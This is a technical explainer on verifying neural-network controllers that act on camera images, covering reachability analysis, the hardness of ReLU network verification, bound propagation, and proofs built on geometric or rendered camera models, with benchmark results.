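# Verifying policies that act on camera images: exact, probabilistic and approximate guarantees

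## What it means to verify a policy that acts on images

A vision-driven policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that chooses actions from camera images. Such policies steer cars, guide aircraft along taxiways and move robot arms that grasp by sight. Verifying one means establishing that the machine it controls will meet a stated requirement, such as staying on the runway, under all, or at least nearly all, conditions in a stated range. Control engineers have mature methods for verifying controllers that work from a few measured quantities. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, still call the problem largely open for controllers that work from images.

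Researchers have taken three broad approaches. Some prove safety for a mathematical or learned model of the camera. Others bound the chance of failure by sampling runs. A third group searches for failures and trains the policy to avoid them, without a formal guarantee. These approaches are hard to compare until it is clear what each is meant to show.

### The braking car

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, turned a small emergency-braking system into a verification benchmark. A car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Its state, the physical quantities that determine how it moves, consists of its distance *d* to the obstacle and its speed *v*. A front-facing camera in a driving simulator produces a 32-by-32-pixel image twenty times a second. One neural network estimates the distance from that image,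 and a second turns the estimate into a braking command *u* between 0 and 1. The second network also receives the car's true speed, so the system has to estimate only the distance from the image.

Akinwande and colleagues read the car's physics off the released model. The car decelerates at 2.53 + 5.40*u* metres per second squared, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds:

$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u)$$

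Each run starts 0 to 60 metres away, at 0 to 30 m/s, and lasts at most 238 steps. Some starts cannot be safe under any policy, because even full braking from 30 m/s takes more than 57 metres. The task is therefore to identify the starts from which the car always stops in time.

Written generally, one turn of the closed loop is

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; C(P(s_t, e_t))\big)$$

and it reads from the inside out. The camera *P* turns the state *s* and the environment *e* (here lighting and weather) into an image, the controller *C* turns the image into a command, and the dynamics *f* turn the command into the next state, from which the camera takes its next image. For the braking car *P* also passes the speed along. *C* is a file of weights and *f* is the two lines of arithmetic above. *P* is a lens pointed at a street, and nobody has a formula for it.

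### The requirement and the reachable set

Akinwande and colleagues state the requirement as a reach-avoid property, meaning that every run must eventually enter a goal set and never enter an unsafe set. For the car, the goal is *v* ≤ 0 and the unsafe set is *d* ≤ 0. Refuting the two halves generally takes different evidence. As Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a single recorded crash refutes "never crashes". Refuting "eventually arrives" takes an argument, because a longer run might have arrived. In the braking benchmark, only the avoid half is difficult, because the car reaches the goal even with no braking command. From 30 m/s, it stops at step 238, exactly at the time limit.

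The central object is the reachable set, all the states that the closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states. Cai and colleagues define it step by step, with *R*ₖ containing every state that some allowed start and some sequence of environments can produce after *k* steps. The system is safe up to step *k* if and only if none of the sets *R*₀ to *R*ₖ overlaps the unsafe set. This definition lets the environment change freely between steps, so it includes runs in which the light jumps from noon to dusk and back within a tenth of a second. A proof that covers all these runs also covers the real ones, but a policy can fail the proof because of changes in the environment that never happen in reality.

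Forward analysis starts from the initial states and computes which states the loop can reach from them, while backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and computes which states lead into it. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), forward sets are suited to checking whether one worst-case set of initial states is safe, whereas backward sets show in general which states are safe to start from.

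The exact set of reachable states usually cannot be computed. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, state this for nonlinear systems in general. The standard remedy is to compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

If cars start between 26.4 and 27.0 metres from the obstacle, at 20.1 to 20.4 m/s, and the analysis has established only that the braking command lies between 0.9 and 1, then one step later the distance lies between 25.38 and 26.00 metres and the speed between 19.70 and 20.03 m/s. The rectangle with those sides contains every state the cars can be in, but also some they can't. For example, one corner pairs 25.38 metres with 19.70 m/s, but a car at 25.38 metres must have started at the top speed of 20.4 m/s, and no command in the range slows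 it below 20.00 m/s. The next step of the analysis starts from the whole rectangle, including these impossible states. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes how looseness about the network's outputs compounds over time, because those outputs influence the next inputs.

If the enlarged set does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the real one. If they do overlap, the real set may still be safe, since the overlap may consist entirely of states added by the enlargement. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) therefore call such regions of the state space inconclusive rather than unsafe.

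### Sound and complete

Within its stated model, a sound method never declares an unsafe system safe. A complete method always reaches a verdict if given enough time. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a complete solver never answers "unknown", and every violation it reports is real. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares verification to hypothesis testing. If the hypothesis is that something bad can happen, a sound verifier never misses a case where it can, and a complete one never raises a false alarm.

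A program that answered "not proven" to every question would be sound, so it also matters how much of the state space a method resolves. Some sound methods also become more precise as they run. A user can stop the algorithm in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) at any iteration and still have a set that encloses the true reachable set, and the excess shrinks towards zero as the computation continues.

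A guarantee that holds "within its stated model" depends on that model's arithmetic as well as its stand-in for the camera. Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds in 32-bit floating point and expressly do not claim soundness against rounding errors inside the software library that produces them.

### One decision and a whole run

Most neural-network verifiers check a single decision, without modeling any physics. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this as checking whether any input in a set *X* produces an output in an unacceptable set *Y*. For the car, *X* might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by a small amount per pixel, and *Y* every braking command below 0.9.

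Such an answer can be correct at every step of a run that ends in a crash. If the car is 27 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, full braking stops it after 25.7 metres, with 1.3 metres to spare. Suppose a verifier has proved that the command stays within 0.1 of full braking for every image that can arise on the way. The shortfall looks harmless at any single step, because the car slows by at most 0.027 m/s less than it would under full braking. But a policy that brakes at 0.9 throughout satisfies the proven statement and needs 27.6 metres to stop, so the car reaches the obstacle after 47 steps, still moving at about 3 m/s.

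Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety over a long horizon as errors compound. Feedback also makes verification harder, because the policy's commands determine which states, and so which images, come next. A policy that brakes late will see the obstacle up close while moving faster than a better policy ever would at that distance. A test set of images collected under the better policy may not contain the situations that matter.

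One kind of one-step statement can cover a whole run. Suppose a set of states contains nothing unsafe, and from every state in it, under every allowed environment, the next state is also in the set. Then a run that starts in the set stays in it and is therefore safe. Barrier functions, which Manganaris and colleagues survey, certify this sort of invariance. However, someone has to find the set, and the one-step statement has to include the physics as well as the network.

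### Four kinds of claim

Published results on vision-driven policies make claims of four kinds, which differ in what would count as a refutation.

| Claim | Example for the braking car | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for every image in a set | From these starts the car stops in time, whichever images from the set arrive | Images outside the set |
| Failure chance at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | At most 1 run in 1,000 ends in a crash, with 99% confidence | Which runs crash, and what happens under conditions unlike the sampled ones |
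| An estimate that converges as samples grow | 0.2% of simulated runs crashed | The size of the error at the present number of runs |
| No failure found | 5,000 simulated runs, no crash | Whether a crash exists |

A proof over a set of images covers every image in the set and no others. Katz and colleagues, for instance, guarantee that an aircraft stays on the runway for all images their learned image generator can produce. Cai and colleagues, who use the same kind of generator, state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

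The bound with ε and δ contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. ε caps how often the car will crash in future runs, if conditions keep coming from the same source as in the test. An unlucky test sample can make a bad policy look good, and δ caps the chance of that.

Corso and colleagues score each run 1 if it breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise, and define the failure probability as the average score over the conditions a system may meet. The share of simulated runs that crash approaches this probability as the number of runs grows, but convergence alone gives no bound at any finite number of runs. For example, if one run in 1,000 crashes, a batch of 100 independent runs contains no crash about nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then zero. This convergence is much weaker than that of the shrinking reachable set above, which encloses the true set whenever the computation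 stops. Turning the estimate into a bound requires a further statistical argument.

Falsification searches for a concrete run that breaks the requirement. A single crash proves that the policy can fail, at least in the simulator. If the search ends with "no failure found", Manganaris and colleagues hold that this offers no guarantee of correctness. Corso and colleagues are somewhat more generous, writing that confidence grows with additional sampling and that testers deem a system safe after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. Blind random search can miss rare failures, so testers usually guide the search with a measure such as how close the car came to the obstacle, and look hardest where that distance is small. Even then, the strength of the evidence from an empty result depends on how good the search was, and there is usually no independent way to tell.

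These claims can also be combined. Akinwande and colleagues first look for crashes with 5,000 random samples in each small cell of the state space, and attempt a proof only where they find none. They reached a verdict on every cell of the grayscale braking benchmark this way, using a learned generator in place of the camera.

The kind of claim a group pursues depends mostly on the size of the system and on who has to be convinced. Proofs over sets of images come largely from aerospace and formal-methods groups, who work on safety-critical tasks with networks small enough to analyse. Katz and colleagues, at Stanford's aeronautics department, wanted guarantees for autonomous taxiing. Cai and colleagues, at Stony Brook and MIT, had funding from the research offices of the US Air Force and Navy. Corso and colleagues, a team from Stanford and NASA, observe that estimates of failure probability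 matter to whoever has to accept or certify a finished product. Developers of large systems mostly search for failures, because black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, is often the only feasible option at that size. Marzari and colleagues recommend solvers that return counterexamples for debugging, probabilistic methods for high-dimensional policies, and analysis of whole runs when the guarantee has to hold in deployment. These groups overlap. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford is an author of the taxiing proofs, the black-box survey and the 2026 braking results, and *Algorithms for Validation*, which he wrote with Katz and others, teaches falsification, failure-probability estimation and reachability as parts of one subject.

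## Why exact guarantees fail to carry over to images

Exact verification already works for some controllers that read a few physical quantities. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of 45 neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network reads five numbers that describe the two aircraft. One property is that the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower. Three inequalities define these inputs, one for the distance and one for each aircraft's speed. Nobody can write such inequalities for camera images, and the proof also becomes much harder to compute.

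### No formula for the images

To verify a policy over a range of states *S* and conditions *E*, a verifier needs the set of images that can reach the policy,

$$X = \{\,P(s,e) : s \in S,\; e \in E\,\}$$

or at least a set that contains it. Without a formula for the camera *P*, nobody can write *X* down. Sydney Katz and colleagues ran into this with their taxiing aircraft. "The aircraft stays on the runway" is easy to express in terms of sideways offset and heading error. But the controller reads 8-by-16-pixel images, so a user would have to define every arrangement of 128 brightness values that looks like a runway.

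The set of runway images is also difficult to verify over because it is not convex. These verifiers require a convex input set, which contains every blend of any two of its members. Suppose the centre line lies left of the middle in one photograph and right of it in another. Any convex set that contains both photographs also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which shows two faint lines that no camera on that runway would record.

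According to Sydney Katz and colleagues, these difficulties have led researchers to focus on images that differ from one recorded image by at most a small amount δ per pixel. This set is a simple box, but it covers only sensor noise, not changes in lighting or skid marks on the runway.

Enlarging the box doesn't solve the problem, because a larger box can also contain images that no policy could steer by. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, a painted line has brightness 0.7 and the asphalt 0.4, and a cloud darkens the whole scene by 0.2. A box with δ = 0.2, which lets each pixel change by up to 0.2 independently, contains the darkened image, but it also contains an image in which the line and the asphalt both have brightness 0.55, so the line is invisible. The proof may therefore fail even for a policy that handles clouds well. The taxiing controller's preprocessing shifts every image to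 an average brightness of 0.5, which cancels an even darkening but not a shadow across half of the runway.

Manganaris and colleagues write that, in robotics generally, complete and correct specifications become harder to write as the system becomes harder to model. One response is to train an image generator and verify the policy on every image it can produce.

### Checking a ReLU network is NP-hard

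Even given the set of images, a verifier would still have to establish what the network does on all of them. Most of this work concerns networks with the ReLU activation, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). A ReLU node is active when its input is positive, and passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive nodes, the network is a linear function, which a verifier can analyze efficiently with linear programming. But *n* nodes have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and a solver that goes through them has to check them all in the worst case, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains.

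To show that the problem is hard in general, Guy Katz and colleagues encoded 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. In the encoding, each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. For a clause with the three terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the network computes

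$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output node adds up these values. With *m* clauses, some input makes the output equal *m* if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. A program that decides whether a ReLU network can produce a given output therefore also solves 3-SAT. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

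This leaves a gap, because a network input can also take values between 0 and 1. With every input at ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the original device for excluding such values does not work. (Guy Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version as well.) Their replacement computes, for each input,

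$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

which is zero only at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. Requiring *z* = 0 for every input closes the gap.

Verification remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, extends the result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

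### What the worst case leaves open

The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no method can answer all such questions in polynomial time, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 ReLU nodes, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) activation patterns, yet Reluplex proved properties of them. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU relations, and then repairs violated relations one at a time. As it works, it derives bounds on the nodes' inputs, which can show, for instance, that a node's input is never negative and its inactive case can be ignored. It splits a node into active and inactive cases only when repeated repairs fail. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls delaying splits in this way promising in practice, although the worst case remains exponential.

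The theorem also concerns exact answers. A sound method that may return "unknown" can run in polynomial time, which is why most methods for verifying image-based policies are incomplete.

Sälzer and Lange trace the difficulty to the ReLU nodes. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if their number stays below a fixed bound, but this is little help for vision, where even small networks have many nodes. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) verified controllers with just two convolutional and two fully connected layers. By the layer sizes they list, each has about 9,900 ReLU nodes, 33 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Node count alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify, since many nodes may never switch between active and inactive over the inputs being checked. Still, Sälzer and Lange think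 it unlikely that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks for which the exact problem is easy.

### Pixels as dimensions

The taxiing proofs divide the state space into cells and compute which steering commands are possible in each. The same procedure fails in image space because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of two state variables into 128 bins gives 128² = 16,384 cells. Dividing each of 128 pixels into only two bins, dark and light, gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells, which would take a computer about 10²² years to check at a billion cells per second.

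Bound propagation avoids checking every cell by passing a whole box of images through the network at once. The computation it needs grows far more slowly with the number of pixels than a cell-by-cell check, but the resulting bounds can be loose.

### Propagating bounds through a network

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, works layer by layer. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, where input *i* lies between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ. The sum is largest when each input with a positive weight equals *u*ᵢ and each input with a negative weight equals *l*ᵢ, and smallest when these choices are reversed. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of this range with zero. Repeating this for each layer produces a range that contains every output the network can give.

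For *x* between −1 and 1, the function *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) equals |*x*|, so its true range is [0, 1]. Each of the two terms lies in [0, 1], and interval propagation adds these ranges to get [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same *x*.

Linear relaxation keeps that record. It encloses each node between two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. If a node's input *z* runs from a negative *l* to a positive *u*, then

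$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the example, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives *f* ≤ 1, the true maximum. CROWN, one of the methods in Everett's tutorial, propagates such linear bounds through many layers.

Linear bounds are not always this tight. The function *g*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − ½) is 0 for negative *x*, then rises to ½ and stays there, like a brake command that reaches its limit. Its true range on [−1, 1] is [0, ½]. Interval propagation gives [−½, 1], and linear relaxation gives [−¼, ¾] even with the best choice of α for each node.

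### Splitting what remains undecided

Branch-and-bound tightens such results by splitting the input set. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole set and stops if the bounds settle the question. Otherwise it splits the set in two, bounds each part, and keeps splitting the parts that remain unsettled. For *g*, one split at *x* = 0 is enough. On the left, both nodes are inactive, so *g* is exactly 0. On the right, ReLU(*x*) is *x*, and a linear relaxation of the other node gives bounds of exactly [0, ½].

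A verifier can also split on a ReLU node, treating its active and inactive cases as separate subproblems. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex this way. Each round of splitting can double the number of subproblems left to solve, so the total may grow exponentially, and the hardness theorem makes it unlikely that any method can avoid this in every case.

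Geng and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and tightness in a closed loop. They replaced the camera with a learned model that generates a 96-by-96-pixel image for each state, and followed ten small sets of starting states for 20 control steps. For each set, they computed lower and upper bounds on the margin by which the runs meet the requirement. The table shows the average gap between these bounds (smaller is better) and the average computing time per set. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart.

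| Method | Gap, braking car | Time | Gap, CartPole | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1.960 | 0.13 s | 0.695 | 0.07 s |
| Linear relaxation, faster variant | 0.624 | 1.85 s | 0.013 | 0.81 s |
| Linear relaxation, CROWN | 0.231 | 98 s | 0.010 | 53 s |
| Star sets, a more detailed description of sets | 0.205 | 149 s | 0.010 | 894 s |

Interval propagation is much faster, but using smaller cells did not make up for its loose bounds. Geng and colleagues gave each method 800 seconds on a version of CartPole with four uncertain state variables. Interval propagation made 132,689 verifier calls in that time and certified nothing. With the same uniform splitting, the faster linear relaxation left 27 percent of the starting states undecided, and a better rule for choosing the splits reduced this to 8 percent. On a braking task with four uncertain quantities, even the better rule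 left 56 percent undecided.

### Looseness compounds

The excess from each step multiplies over a run. If every step makes the set 10 percent wider than necessary, the set is about 117 times as wide as necessary after 50 steps. A run of the braking car can last 238 steps, enough for an excess of just 2 percent per step to make the set about 111 times as wide as necessary.

A good controller counteracts this growth because it steers different states toward the same target, but the analysis reflects this only if it tracks which correction belongs to which state. Suppose a policy halves an aircraft's sideways offset at every step, so that *p*′ = *p* − ½*p*, and the offset starts between −1 and 1 metre. The true offset is within half a metre after one step and within a millimetre after ten. An analysis that bounds the offset and the correction separately must allow for a 1-metre offset with a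 half-metre correction in the wrong direction, so its bound grows to 1.5 metres after one step and about 58 metres after ten.

Geng and colleagues also investigated where the excess comes from in practice. They compared their computed sets with sets from 4,096 simulated runs, and with a version that estimated the true range of commands by dense sampling, so that only the physics added excess. The image model and the controller together caused between 67 and 78 percent of the excess on average, depending on the task. Their share was 36 to 62 percent for starting sets that spanned 1 percent of each variable's range, because the images barely change across so small a set, and 83 to 96 percent for sets that spanned 10 percent. Starting from small sets therefore helps, but the number needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

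### Policies with memory

A single image usually doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The braking benchmark avoids this difficulty by giving the controller the car's true speed. A policy with nothing but a camera has to compare images over time, either by reading several recent frames together or by keeping an internal memory *h* that it updates with every image *o*:

$$u_t = C(o_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = M(o_t, h_t)$$

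When a policy has memory, two cars at the same distance and speed may brake differently because their cameras recorded different images on the way. A verifier must therefore compute the reachable pairs of state and memory, not just list the possible commands for each cell of the state space. Computing these pairs requires knowing which histories of images are feasible.

Treating the frames as independent is sound but very loose. At 20 m/s and 20 frames per second, a car travels about 1 metre between frames. Suppose the analysis places the car within a range 0.6 metres wide at each of two successive frames. If any position in the first range can be paired with any position in the second, the car could have travelled 0.4 to 1.6 metres. A policy that infers speed from the two frames could then infer any speed from 8 to 32 m/s, although every car that actually passed through both ranges was travelling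 at about 20 m/s. To exclude the impossible pairs, the analysis has to track how positions in the frames are related, and the input grows with every frame. Four frames of 96 by 96 pixels make an input of 36,864 numbers.

Quantities that the camera doesn't show make verification harder even for a policy without memory. In the CartPole task, the image depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not on their velocities. Geng and colleagues tested a splitting rule from earlier work that measures how strongly the current command depends on each variable. The current command doesn't depend on the cart's velocity, so the rule never split that variable, and 86 percent of the starting states remained undecided. The rule that left only 8 percent undecided compares commands over a whole simulated run, where the velocity has an effect because it changes the cart's position in later images.

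Few tools can verify policies with memory. In the comparison table of Marzari and colleagues, the methods listed for recurrent networks, which have an internal memory, all check one decision at a time. The requirements for such systems are also hard to state. Manganaris and colleagues found a few specification languages that handle either randomness or partial observability (when sensors show only part of the state), but none that handles both.

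### What faster computers could change

More computing power would help most with loose bounds. On the braking task, CROWN's bounds are less than half as wide as those of the faster linear relaxation but take about 53 times as long to compute, so a machine a hundred times faster could compute them for every cell. A faster machine could also handle more and smaller cells. With four state variables, halving the width of the cells in every direction multiplies their number by 16, so a thousandfold speed-up would allow cells about 5.6 times narrower.

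When verification time doubles with each additional ReLU node or pixel, a thousandfold speed-up lets a verifier handle only about ten more in the same time. That gain is negligible for a controller with thousands of nodes, so progress depends on algorithms that resolve most nodes without splitting them into active and inactive cases. Given a model of the camera and the physics, a verifier can compute a set that contains every feasible history. Faster machines would reduce the time this takes, but the verifier cannot do it without a camera model.

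A faster verifier still needs a specified set of images to check. Whether that set is wide enough to include, for example, low sun on wet asphalt depends on the camera, the road and the weather, and finding out requires measurements or a trustworthy model of the camera.

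## Proof from an explicit geometric model of the camera

For a painted runway, explicit equations determine where each point appears in the image, given the point's position, the camera's pose (its position and orientation) and a few lens constants. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) propose training the controller on data as usual but verifying it against these equations.

Outsiders can check the assumptions behind this proof, because an engineer can measure the runway's width and calibrate the camera's focal length. The equations also hold for every position in a range, including those where no one has taken a photograph. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that other camera models lack this property because their developers have only tested them on samples.

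### One runway edge in pixels

The pinhole model treats the lens as a single point through which all light passes. If something lies *X* metres to the right of the camera, *Y* metres below it and *Z* metres ahead, it appears in the image at column *u* and row *v*:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + \frac{w}{2}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + \frac{h}{2}$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, and *w* and *h* are the width and height of the image. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) simulates a landing aircraft with *f* = 250 and an image of 200 by 200 pixels.

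Suppose this camera looks straight along a runway 40 metres wide, from 30 metres above the centre line. The runway's left edge is 20 metres to the left of the camera. The point on this edge 100 metres ahead appears at column 250 × (−20)/100 + 100 = 50 and row 175, and the point 500 metres ahead appears at column 90 and row 115. Straight lines stay straight under this projection, so the edge between the two points appears as the line from (50, 175) to (90, 115).

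If the aircraft drifts *x* metres to the right, the near end moves to column 50 − 2.5*x* and the far end to column 90 − 0.5*x*, while their rows stay the same. For any drift of up to 2 metres either way, the near end lies between columns 45 and 55 and the far end between 89 and 91. Both positions depend on the same *x*, so the model keeps the two ends moving together, a constraint that is lost when each pixel of a photograph can vary independently within fixed bounds.

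The calculation is harder when the aircraft can also pitch, which introduces sines and cosines, or when its distance is uncertain, which requires dividing by an uncertain number.

### Making the camera part of the network

A ReLU network can only represent piecewise-linear functions, so it cannot reproduce the division by *Z* exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft by the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway edge, (50, 175) and (90, 115) in the example, instead of by its position in metres. They add a fifth number, computed from these four, so that everything that follows is piecewise linear.

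Their camera produces black-and-white images, in which a pixel is on if a runway edge passes through it. They test this by checking whether the edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides. For example, one side runs from (69, 146) to (70, 146). At row 146 the runway edge is at column 69.33, so the ends of the side lie at −0.33 and +0.67 relative to it, on opposite sides of the edge's line. The ends of the runway edge, at rows 175 and 115, also lie on opposite sides of row 146. The pixel's side and the runway edge therefore cross, and the pixel is on.

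ReLU nodes can carry out this comparison. Two numbers *a* and *b* have the same sign exactly when |*a* + *b*| = |*a*| + |*b*|, and two ReLU nodes can compute an absolute value. For each runway edge, the test takes 68 ReLU nodes per pixel, or 17,408 for an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The camera and the pixel grid fix the weights of these nodes, so they need no training. Santa Cruz and Shoukry place them in front of the controller to form a single network that maps the aircraft's coordinates to a steering command.

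The closed-loop proof divides the coordinate space into 16³ = 4,096 cells. For each cell, it first uses the aircraft's physics to calculate how far the command anywhere in the cell may deviate from the command at the centre without breaking the requirement. A neural-network verifier then checks that the combined network stays within that limit. Because this check doesn't involve the physics, an existing one-decision verifier can do it.

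In their experiment, the aircraft had to avoid one unsafe combination of position, altitude and pitch during landing. The controller had two layers of 128 nodes. Calculating the allowance took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each value they tried, and checking the network took an average of 76 seconds per cell. At that rate, checking all 4,096 cells would take about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe, but the physics analysis covered only the next 20 steps, or 2 seconds of flight. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out image noise and that the amount of computation rises with the number of pixels.

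### Scenes with several moving parts

A runway seen from the air moves as one rigid object. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) handles scenes whose parts move differently, such as Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms that swings from a fixed point.

The method first cuts the image into layers, one for each moving part, and describes how each layer moves with the state. The first arm rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The second rotates by its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first arm, by *r* cos θ₁ and *r* sin θ₁ if the first arm is *r* pixels long. A range of joint angles therefore gives a range of rotations and shifts.

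The next step is to bound each pixel of each layer over that range. For this they use DeepG, an earlier tool that computes linear bounds on the pixels of a rotated or shifted image. They then stack the layers again. If layer *i* has colour *Y*ᵢ at a pixel and covers a fraction αᵢ of it, the combined colour is

$$Y = Y_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i Y_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n}(1-\alpha_j)$$

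where *Y*₀ is the background. For example, if a black arm covers between 20 and 60 percent of a pixel on a white background, the pixel's brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Bound propagation through the controller and the physics then gives a box of possible next states, from which the procedure starts again.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on CartPole, Acrobot and a pendulum, with six-layer controllers that read colour images. The table shows how many seconds it took to bound the images.

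| Image size | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

From the first row to the last, the number of pixels grows 16-fold and the time grows 4- to 12-fold, so image size is much less of an obstacle here than in NNLander-VeriF. The length of the run is a bigger obstacle. The computed sets were useful for "several timesteps", but they widened with every step, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. They also tended to be looser for larger images, but each image size had its own controller, so the larger images may not be the cause.

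These simulators draw simple flat shapes, which are easy to separate into layers. Estornell and colleagues say their method suits training in simulation, and that using it on real scenes would require a further guarantee that the simulation matches them.

### Rendering a reconstructed scene

Most places are too complicated to describe by hand as a few polygons or layers. Software can instead reconstruct them from photographs as *Gaussian splats*, large collections of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To produce an image, a renderer projects the blobs onto the image plane and blends their colours from front to back.

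Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute lower and upper bounds on every pixel for a whole range of camera poses. Most of the renderer consists of additions and multiplications, which bound propagation handles well, but sorting the blobs by depth does not fit this scheme. If any of several blobs could be the nearest, a simple bound counts each of them as if it were in front, and their colours can add up to an impossible white. Li and colleagues replace the sorting with a comparison of every pair:

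$$\text{colour} = \sum_i a_i c_i \prod_j \bigl(1 - a_j\,[\,d_i > d_j\,]\bigr)$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the opacity of blob *i* at the pixel, *c*ᵢ its colour and *d*ᵢ its depth. The bracket is 1 if blob *j* is in front of blob *i* and 0 otherwise. For a known camera pose, the formula gives the same colour as sorting. In a test with three blobs and an uncertain position, it lowered the upper bound on one pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575. The highest value found by random sampling was 0.574.

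The method can process large scenes, but the bounds are often loose. The table shows some results. The gap is the distance between the lower and upper bound on a pixel's colour, averaged over the image. It is 0 if the bounds fix the colour exactly and √3 ≈ 1.73 if they allow anything from black to white. The last column shows the gap found by randomly sampling camera poses, which can underestimate the true gap but not overestimate it.

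| Scene | Blobs | Camera uncertainty | Image | Time | Computed gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,000 | 10 m along one axis, split into 200 parts | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Toy bulldozer | 57,000 | 10 cm, split into 20 parts | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Airport | 878,000 | 0.001 radians about one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Garden | 524,000 | 0.05 scene units along one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
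| Tree stump | 751,000 | 0.002 scene units | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

In 10 of the 13 tests that Li and colleagues list for camera movement, at least one pixel had a gap of 1.73, which means the analysis did not narrow down its colour at all. An older method for scenes built from triangles sometimes gave tighter average bounds, but it was up to 14 times slower and could not handle a rotating camera.

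Long, thin blobs cause much of the looseness in the bounds, and retraining the bulldozer scene with a penalty on such blobs made the bounds much tighter. The method can also bound the effects of changes in the scene itself. With the camera fixed, Li and colleagues moved the trees by up to a metre and varied their colour and opacity.

Li and colleagues leave closed-loop verification to future work, and long running times would make it difficult. Even at the garden scene's 5 minutes per step, verifying a 238-step run of the braking car would take about 20 hours for a single cell of starting states.

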